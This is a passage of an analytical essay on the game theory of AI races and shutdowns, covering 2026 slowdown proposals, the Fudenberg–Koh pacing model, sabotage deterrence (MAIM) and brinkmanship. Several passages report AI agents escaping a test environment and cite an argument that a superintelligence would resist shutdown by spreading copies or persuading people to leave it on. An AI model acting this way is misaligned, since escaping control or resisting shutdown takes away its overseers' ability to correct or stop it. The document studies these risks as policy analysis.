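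The main result on AI concerned its military use. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes the interview, in which he also said that American companies needed to keep their lead. The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips earlier that week. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by late November how the pledge would work.

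It is unclear whether officials held the November round separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. What they have agreed so far resembles the approach in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), which argues that the two countries can make the race safer but cannot slow it.

Neither the military pledge nor the incident channel requires anyone to switch off a running system. The pledge restricts what a military system may do while it is on, which could make two such systems less likely to escalate against each other. The channel could warn a state that its rival's AI had escaped control, giving the state reason to check its own AI. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel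 or what either side would do after an alert.

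## The 2026 proposals to slow AI together, and how leaders and laggards differ

While Washington and Beijing were arranging their dialogue, the heads of the leading American AI companies began proposing to slow or pause AI development. None of their proposals would switch off a running system. But some companies and countries are further ahead than others, which matters as much for a shutdown as for a slowdown.

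### What the companies proposed

In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it within about a day, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

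Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because a company that slows down alone risks defeat. A company faces the same risk in an assurance game. This risk means that the loss from stopping alone, c, exceeds the harm to the operator, h. To tell the two games apart, we would have to know whether a company would still race if its rivals had slowed down.

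On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In support, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support within nine hours.

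Such support is weak evidence of what the companies would do, by Aumann's argument about promises. David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers that make up a model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic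 would extend it if necessary.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had already finished pretraining one group of models and would use the delay for their later training. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. Anthropic's existing models kept running throughout, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

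### A race with a moving safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay within two weeks. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so it can stand still but never fall. A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh call this speed g, but it is v here because g already means the gain from running alone.

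There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. Firms that "pace" develop at exactly speed v, so they move along the threshold and take no risk.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises the growth of its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β. If α = 2, β = 1 and v = 1/2, and the firms start level on the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 when both race and at half that rate when both pace. Racing together adds 0.5 to growth but exposes both firms to disaster, so they prefer to pace together if the hazard is above 0.5.

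If one firm expects the other to race whatever happens, it loses 2 × 1/2 = 1 in growth by slowing down from 1 to 1/2, because its rival's progress hurts it just as much either way. It therefore does better to race unless the hazard is above 1. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α. Because the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms.

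| Effective hazard | Equilibrium between level firms on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 1 | Both pace |

The middle row is an assurance game. In the top row, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so it isn't a prisoner's dilemma, though it looks like one. Neither firm would gain from an agreement to pace. Everyone else may still want them to slow down, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They note that firms that also cared about the damage to society would pace more readily. Regulation is therefore needed when the hazard to profits is low, even if both firms understand the danger perfectly.

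This version is not a prisoner's dilemma because each firm immediately sees the other's progress and can respond, much as states can in the repeated games. Permanent pacing is possible whenever it is worth more to both firms than racing.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If v rises from 1/2 to 3/4, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.9, which used to produce an assurance game, now makes both firms pace. Stronger rivalry lowers only the first cutoff. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, joint racing brings so little growth that a hazard of 0.25 is enough to make joint pacing worthwhile, but a firm will still slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same.

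A greater danger also favours pacing in this model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of cases in which players race even though they expect to lose from it. This is partly a matter of definition, because a higher risk means players expect to lose from racing in more cases. But the two models also differ in how much a lead is worth. In *Strategic Preemption* the winner takes nearly everything, so waiting is worth little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader earns more than its rival but never wins outright, and the rival keeps earning profits even if it never catches up. Their results therefore suit companies competing for customers better than states seeking a decisive military advantage, although they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

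### What the leader and the laggard do

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up with the leader. Its racing adds no danger, because the danger depends only on how close the more capable firm is to the threshold. The leader is more willing to wait if its rival is catching up quickly.

The leader's choice depends on its position relative to the threshold. Below the threshold, it races. On the threshold, it either slows to the speed v and lets the laggard catch up, or keeps racing if its lead is worth more than the safety it would gain. If it is moderately far above, it pauses until safety or the laggard catches up, sometimes after racing a little further to keep its lead longer. If safety is too far behind, waiting isn't worthwhile and the leader never stops. A slowdown that would have benefited the leader early on may therefore no longer benefit it later.

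In Fudenberg and Koh's example the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the laggard has 0.1. If the leader slows down, the laggard draws level after 0.2 units of time. These are the leader's payoffs, as multiples of its current rate of profit. (The 0.3699 comes from their formulas and the other figures from the paper.)

| Leader's choice | Laggard will pace once level | Laggard will keep racing |
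|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| Keep racing | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

If the leader expects the laggard to race forever, it does slightly better by racing too. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% if the laggard races, and raises it by about 7% if the laggard is willing to pace. The leader therefore does better by slowing down if it is more than about 17% confident that the laggard will pace.

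The laggard benefits from the leader's slowdown whether or not it keeps its promise to pace later, so the promise is worth little by itself. But once the two are level, the laggard gets 0.4 by pacing with the leader and 0.3448 by restarting the race, relative to its rate of profit at that point. It therefore has good reason to keep its promise if it expects the leader to keep pacing.

Anthropic's delay resembles the leader's slowdown in this example. A company might slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same once they catch up, because it thinks the risk is high enough to justify a short delay even if they don't, or because it would lose little by delaying. We can't tell from outside which reason applied.

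Amodei is less hopeful about China. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead and threaten national security. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also waits only until the laggard draws level. But Amodei assumes that a Chinese laggard would then keep racing, whereas in the model's pacing equilibrium it would slow down.

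If the firms are patient enough, they can earn more by taking turns than by pacing together, with one developing beyond the threshold while the other holds back. Taking turns is cooperative, but it exposes everyone to danger that joint pacing would avoid. A government that lets companies design their own slowdown could end up with a similar arrangement.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

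The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows exactly how capable the other is. Real companies use their newest AI models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which new capability stays hidden and brings neither profit nor danger.

A firm that races secretly during the lag builds up a lead before its rival can respond. When the rival notices, it starts racing too, but both now have the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Joint pacing is worth 0.4, and Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these values for cheating:

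| Lag before the rival notices | Value of racing secretly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

If the lag is longer than 0.61, each firm does better to cheat, although both would be better off pacing than racing. Secrecy has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The limit is much tighter when the danger is smaller, falling to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Above 1, no lag is long enough to undermine pacing, because racing isn't worth the risk even to a firm that is never found out. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so none of these lags translates into months.)

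This is the best argument for the evaluators in Amodei's plan. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a group such as METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal progress. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that OpenAI has also committed to the idea. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Rivals could not check that it had waited without someone inside the company.

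But a company that lets evaluators in mainly limits its own ability to cheat. That reassures its rivals, but the company still has to worry about what they are hiding. The evaluators would also have to tell rivals how much progress the company had made, which goes beyond reporting safety incidents or broken commitments.

The assumption that hidden capability does no harm is doubtful, because one of the two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July was an unreleased research system. If an unreleased model is dangerous from the start, a company that races in secret bears the risk before it earns anything from the model. Cheating is then less attractive than in the table, and slowing public releases would not be enough.

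### Earlier models of unequal rivals

In one of the first formal models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), telling rivals how their capabilities compare can make a disaster more likely. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.

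If the teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead determines how careful it can be. Suppose each of two teams considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were more cautious, the laggard would have reason to reduce its own safety and win. The chance of disaster is then 70%, compared with 20% for a lead of 0.8.

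Disaster is less likely when teams know less about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two such teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. This seems to be a reason for evaluators not to publish a company's progress.

This result depends on the higher score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, so that a lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but abandon safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead is nearly decisive, so openness is usually safer than each state knowing only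 its own capability. For example, the United States pursued the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when a lagging state will use a risky technology. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it has caught up. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. With such a rival, the leader makes the race safer by waiting and letting it catch up, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would expect a close race to be the most dangerous. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues let states wait until they understand the technology better, so a state that would gamble while behind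 may have reason to be patient once it catches up.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that laggards are a problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the private risk could reach 90%, and falling behind made them more likely to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard is harmless because its system is less capable than the leader's. But a less capable system built by skipping precautions could be the more dangerous of the two.

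A leader might instead offer the laggard something in return for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain sizes.

### Unequal rivals in the simple model

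The simple model of switching off has so far assumed that both sides have the same g, c and h, but a lead probably changes all three. A leader may gain little more from running alone, so its g is small, but it has a position to lose, so its c is large. A laggard has a large g, because running alone gives it a chance to overtake, and a small c, because it has less to lose. The leader's more capable system may do the leader more harm, although a careless laggard could have the higher h.

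In the prisoner's dilemma where g = 4, c = 6 and h = 2 for both, raising only the leader's h to 5 makes the leader willing to stop if it expects the laggard to stop. But the laggard runs its system whatever the leader does, so the leader is right to distrust it, and both systems stay on. An enforcer needs to penalize only the laggard. A penalty above 4 for running makes stopping the laggard's dominant strategy, and the leader then stops without any penalty.

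If the leader's h is 8, it stops alone and gets −6, while the laggard runs and gets 2. The laggard would reject a joint shutdown, which gives it 0. But if the leader transferred 3 to the laggard in return for its stopping too, the leader would end up with −3 and the laggard with 3, so both would be better off. The transfer could take the form of shared discoveries, as in Stafford and Trager's pact.

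In the assurance game, where g = 4, c = 6 and h = 5 for both sides, each side needs to be 50% confident in the other. If the leader's c is 9 instead, because the leader has more to lose, the leader needs to be 80% confident. The laggard still needs only 50%, so a level of trust that is enough for the laggard may not be enough for the leader.

A long lead can have the opposite effect. If the leader could switch off for a while and still be ahead afterwards, its c might be only 4.5. That is below h, so stopping becomes its dominant strategy. The laggard sees the leader stop and, as before, does the same. A secure leader can therefore solve the assurance game by going first, but only if the shutdown is shorter than its lead. A leader in capability is not necessarily secure, because a chatbot's users may leave within days of a shutdown.

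In chicken, where g = 6, c = 4 and h = 5 for both sides, raising one side's h to 7 makes that side stop, and the other keeps running. This removes the risk that both keep running while each waits for the other to stop, but it leaves one suspect system on, the one that does less harm to its operator. Each side therefore has a reason to present its own system to its rival as safe.

The two sides can also be in different games. Suppose that h is 5 for both, but the leader has g = 3 and c = 7 while the laggard has g = 6 and c = 4:

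| Leader's payoff, laggard's payoff | Laggard stops | Laggard runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| Leader runs | −2, −4 | −5, −5 |

The leader wants to do whatever the laggard does, as in an assurance game, while the laggard wants to do the opposite of the leader, as in chicken. No combination of choices is stable. If both stop, the laggard switches back on, and the leader then does the same. The laggard responds by switching off, and the leader stops again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random and stops half the time, so both systems are on a quarter of the time.

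With these payoffs, the laggard should stop first, although people who want a joint shutdown often look to the leader to set an example. If the leader stops first, the laggard runs and the leader gets −7, so the leader won't do it. If the laggard stops first, the leader stops too and both get 0, which the laggard prefers to the −5 it would get by running. The laggard must also believe that the leader would notice and respond if it switched back on, since it could otherwise gain 1 by cheating.

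These numbers are based on the assumption that a lead is worth keeping but extending it is not worth much. For a leader close to a decisive advantage, g could be the larger of the two, and then the leader would be the one with a reason to hold out.

### What a pause leaves running

Fudenberg and Koh's results don't apply well to a shutdown, because a firm in their model can stop adding capability but cannot switch off what it already has. If that capability is already above the safety threshold, the hazard continues during the pause until safety catches up.

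This risk can be large. In their example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above the threshold. If two equally capable firms pause when they are 0.3 above it, safety, which advances at 1/2, takes 0.6 units of time to reach them. The formulas give a 44% chance of disaster in the meantime.

Switching both systems off would remove that risk at once, but the firms would earn nothing during the shutdown. Relative to current profit, the pause is worth about 0.25 to each firm, racing about 0.22, and a shutdown of the same length only about 0.07, even if every customer returns afterwards. Firms that care only about profit would therefore agree to the pause and refuse the shutdown. This example exaggerates the difference because its firms discount the future steeply, but a shutdown always costs a firm its present income as well as its growth.

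In the model, the hazard depends only on the most capable system, so if only the leader switches off, the benefit depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is 0.3 above the threshold and the laggard 0.1 above it, the leader's shutdown would cut the hazard by two thirds. If they were level, it would not reduce the hazard at all. A leader that waits for its rival to catch up before switching off therefore loses the chance to reduce the hazard by acting alone.

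After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, Nolan reports. The model had no customers, so OpenAI lost no income from it and nobody outside the company depended on it.

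## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI as a game of chicken

The AI companies' proposals to slow down rely on agreement, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states restrain each other with threats. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

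### How the threat should work

A rival's superintelligence would threaten a major power whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore conclude that the major power would act before finding out which would happen.

A rival state would also have the means to sabotage an AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the biggest AI projects need data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Sabotage could begin with secret damage to a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects this response has a reason not to start such a project.

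The clearest trigger for sabotage under MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help. These systems would already be running, so a state that gave in to the threat would have to switch them off. MAIM therefore resembles a shutdown more than most pause proposals do, although only the developers would be using the systems.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this kind of standoff as a possible default and lists earlier cases of sabotage, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But unlike the United States and China, neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to respond with.

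The argument in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* depends on two preferences. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. If so, the United States slows down. But it might reason that China doesn't want a war either, and carry on. Each would then be waiting for the other to give way, as in chicken.

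### Brinkmanship and the mixed equilibrium

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked how a state could gain by threatening a war it would hate to fight. Few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a state can take a step that makes war somewhat more likely, such as sending forces to a place where a clash could start by accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Brinkmanship means deliberately creating such a risk in the hope that the other side will find it intolerable first.

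The earlier example of chicken, with g = 6, c = 4, h = 5 and x = 0, has one equilibrium in which only A stops and another in which only B does. Since the operators are identical, their payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other.

The third equilibrium is called mixed because each side chooses at random. If B stops with probability p, A's average payoff from stopping (on the left) equals its average payoff from running (on the right) when

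−4(1 − p) = p − 5(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/2. With other numbers, p is (h − c)/(g − c). In the example, both systems stay on a quarter of the time, and each side gets −2 on average. They would do better to toss a coin for who stops, which would give each an average of −1.5.

In the mixed equilibrium, a side whose system becomes more dangerous to itself is no more likely to switch it off. If A's h rises from 5 to 5.5 while B's stays the same, B must now stop 75% of the time to keep A indifferent, but A still stops only 50% of the time. Real leaders probably don't behave like this, so the probabilities make more sense as a description of how unsure each side is about the other than as a prediction.

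### Giving up the power to stop

Schelling used examples like an army burning the bridge behind it to show that a side can gain by visibly removing its own power to back down. The army cannot retreat, and an enemy that sees this knows the army will have to fight. A firm could do the same by signing contracts that promise hospitals and power companies uninterrupted AI service. A state could hand its air defences over to an AI system and dismiss the people who used to run them.

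Either step raises the dependence cost, d. In the example, a d above 1 makes running better than stopping even if the rival runs. If only A raises its d to 2, B can see that A won't stop, so B does. A then gets 1 and B gets −4. A's dependence costs it nothing, because it never has to switch off. But if both do it, these are the payoffs:

| g = 6, c = 4, h = 5, d = 2 | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
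| A stops | −2, −2 | −6, 1 |
| A runs | 1, −6 | −5, −5 |

Running is now dominant for both. Chicken has become a prisoner's dilemma, and each side gets −5, the worst payoff in the original game.

Deciding whether to commit is also a game of chicken, because each side wants to commit only if its rival hasn't. Suppose both sides decide simultaneously, and they play the original mixed equilibrium if neither commits. Committing yields 1 if the rival holds back and −5 if the rival also commits. Holding back yields −2 if the rival holds back too and −4 if the rival commits. In the mixed equilibrium of this larger game, each side commits three quarters of the time. The chance that both systems stay on rises from 25% to 58%, and the average payoff falls from −2 to −3.5. Both sides would therefore be better off if neither could commit.

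A commitment works only if the rival learns of it while the rival can still respond, so there is a reason to commit early, before anyone knows how dangerous the system is. But if A made its system impossible to switch off and h then turned out to be 8, A would get −2 even with B's system off, when it could have got 0 by stopping.

An operator can also unintentionally lose the power to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could become too costly to switch off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent its own shutdown, and might spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it on. Its operator could then be unable to give way in a crisis.

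Firms are less able than states to commit themselves, because a government can overrule them. A legal order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, but no court could force a nuclear power to switch off its AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that automated its response to an attack on its data centres would be committing itself in the same way.

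### When the threat of sabotage is chicken

MAIM is chicken only if sabotage is so risky that the side threatening it would rather not carry it out. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how risky it must be. A leader decides whether to go ahead with a project, and a laggard then decides whether to sabotage it. If the leader halts, both get 0. If the project succeeds, the leader gains 10 and the laggard loses 10. If sabotage destroys it, the leader loses the 1 it has invested and the laggard loses nothing.

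If sabotage always works and carries no risk, the laggard will certainly use it. The leader would get −1 by going ahead, so it halts. Restraint is therefore self-enforcing, and it doesn't matter which side is more willing to take risks. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM in roughly this way. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas a saboteur acts beforehand to protect itself, so it doesn't have to convince anyone that it would take revenge. Sabotage can also deter even if nobody can prove who did it.

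But carrying out this threat would leave the leader only a little worse off than halting. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its programme whether it halts or suffers an attack, so it may as well try. If sabotage works 80% of the time, going ahead yields 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, which is better than the 0 from halting. The leader halts only if sabotage works at least 91% of the time, or 99% if success is worth 100 rather than 10.

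*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage is unlikely to be so reliable. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and their chips may be spread across many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have damaged. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

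The threat becomes stronger if sabotage could start a war. Keep the 80% success rate and suppose that a war would cost each side 50:

| Chance that sabotage leads to war | Leader's payoff if it goes ahead and the laggard sabotages | Laggard's payoff if it sabotages | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | −2.5 | Leader goes ahead, laggard sabotages |
| 10% | −3.9 | −6.8 | Leader halts |
| 30% | −14.2 | −16.4 | Chicken |

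At 1%, the leader goes ahead and accepts the sabotage, which resembles the war games and the mutual sabotage in Root's prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, the leader would lose by going ahead. The laggard would still rather sabotage the project than lose 10 by letting it succeed, so its threat is believable and the leader halts. At 30%, the laggard would rather let the project succeed than sabotage it. The leader would halt if it were sure of sabotage, and the laggard would give way if it were sure the leader would go ahead. Each therefore has a reason to look more stubborn than it is.

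In this example, the threat deters without a contest of resolve if the risk of war is between about 2% and 17%, which is large enough to frighten the leader and small enough for the laggard to accept. Schelling called this kind of threat one "that leaves something to chance". MAIM's ladder of escalation might help a laggard find such a risk, because the ladder can begin with mild sabotage. But nobody knows how likely a strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be to start a war. If the leader believes the chance is 1% and the laggard believes it is 10%, the leader goes ahead and the laggard attacks.

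The danger of war can restrain a state that ignores the danger of AI itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe caused by AI harms both rivals, whichever of them deploys the AI. The harm cancels out when a state compares leading with following, so its size deters neither side. Either side can avoid a war over sabotage by giving way, so the harm from war does affect its choice.

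### Detection, red lines and escalation

A leader that expects to avoid notice has less reason to halt. At a 10% risk of war, the leader in the example halts only if the laggard has at least a 72% chance of detecting the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility its main objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide its data centres or spread the computing over many sites, and that a rival could struggle to assess even an open project. MIRI says that developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do and can go on improving it after training.

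Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot make a believable threat against activity it can't see without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology, so deterrence could begin with espionage and add verification later. That seems plausible for the United States and China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to be able to follow technical progress inside American projects, because those projects' security probably isn't good enough to prevent this. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore know what an American project is doing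 and still not regard it as a threat.

Knowing when to attack is even harder. Critics compare gradual AI progress to salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. According to Amodei, AI had begun to speed up its own development by September 2026, but a rival could not have named the day this recursion started. MIRI warns that states may have too little time to react if they wait until AI research is fully automated.

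Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. An early, limited act of sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because a rise in the share of research done by AI is much less obvious than a power grid failure.

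The threat of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. The United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so closely that misunderstandings become likely.

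Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but blame the race to superintelligence for them. They argue that if states are going to consider attacking each other's projects anyway, it is safer for them to discuss red lines and begin with limited sabotage. This is a good reply only if states would consider such attacks anyway. Mazarr sees little sign that either government expects a sudden defeat. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, and expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Until then, a public doctrine of sabotage might lead governments to consider attacks they would not otherwise have taken seriously.

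### Whether the leader or the laggard can hold out

The laggard's main strength is that it may have more to lose. If it would lose 30 rather than 10 from the leader's success, it prefers sabotage as long as the risk of war is below about 55%, rather than 17%. The leader then has to take the threat seriously even when carrying it out would be very dangerous. But a country with a weak AI programme may also have few ways to carry out limited sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

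The leader has the advantage of moving first. Once it has gone ahead, the laggard must either accept this or risk a war. Mazarr points out that a leader that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent one. The laggard's threat therefore weakens as the project nears completion, which gives the laggard a reason to strike early, when its evidence is weakest. If neither acts decisively, the outcome also starts to depend on how long each can endure the standoff.

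A leader can also protect its project. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centres against attack, hides its progress, and promises massive retaliation. Suppose hardening cuts the chance that sabotage works from 80% to 40%, and the laggard again stands to lose 10. The leader now halts only if the risk of war is above 10.1%, but the laggard will attack only if the risk is below 9.1%. No level of risk meets both conditions, so MAIM no longer restrains the leader. If the laggard stands to lose 30, it will attack at any risk below 37.5%, and the threat can still work.

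This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* supports them on one point, arguing that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and defend their systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, partly because resilience would not disrupt American progress.

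The disagreement is mostly about how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so a laggard would never face total defeat all at once. If he is right, the laggard has little reason to risk war, and hardening AI projects against sabotage makes both sides safer. But if AI that improves itself could produce a decisive lead within months, hardening would remove one of the few things that might stop the leader.

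A leader could instead try to make its success less frightening to its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. They would only have to believe that this restraint would last until the strategic situation had changed. If such assurances reduced the laggard's expected loss in the original example from 10 to 1, the laggard would risk sabotage only if the chance of war were below 1.6%, and the leader could go ahead in peace. That would be good if the only danger were domination by the leader. But if the system might escape control, the assurances would remove a reason to switch it off and leave both sides exposed to that danger.

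## Experiments and models of market exit, and who stops first

In a standoff between two AI operators, both systems could stay on for months while each side hopes the other will give way. A table of chicken payoffs can't show how long the standoff would last or how much danger would build up, because each side in the table chooses only once. Game theorists study such contests as a war of attrition, in which each player chooses when to give up. Both suffer losses until one gives up, and the other wins a prize. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) traces the game to John Maynard Smith, who introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Economists then applied it to firms, which have left more evidence than AI operators about who stops first.

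### Firms in a shrinking market

If two firms produce more than a shrinking market can absorb, both may lose money even though either could make a profit alone. Each then wants the other to close. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) showed that the larger firm leaves first when both have the same unit costs and neither can close only part of its capacity.

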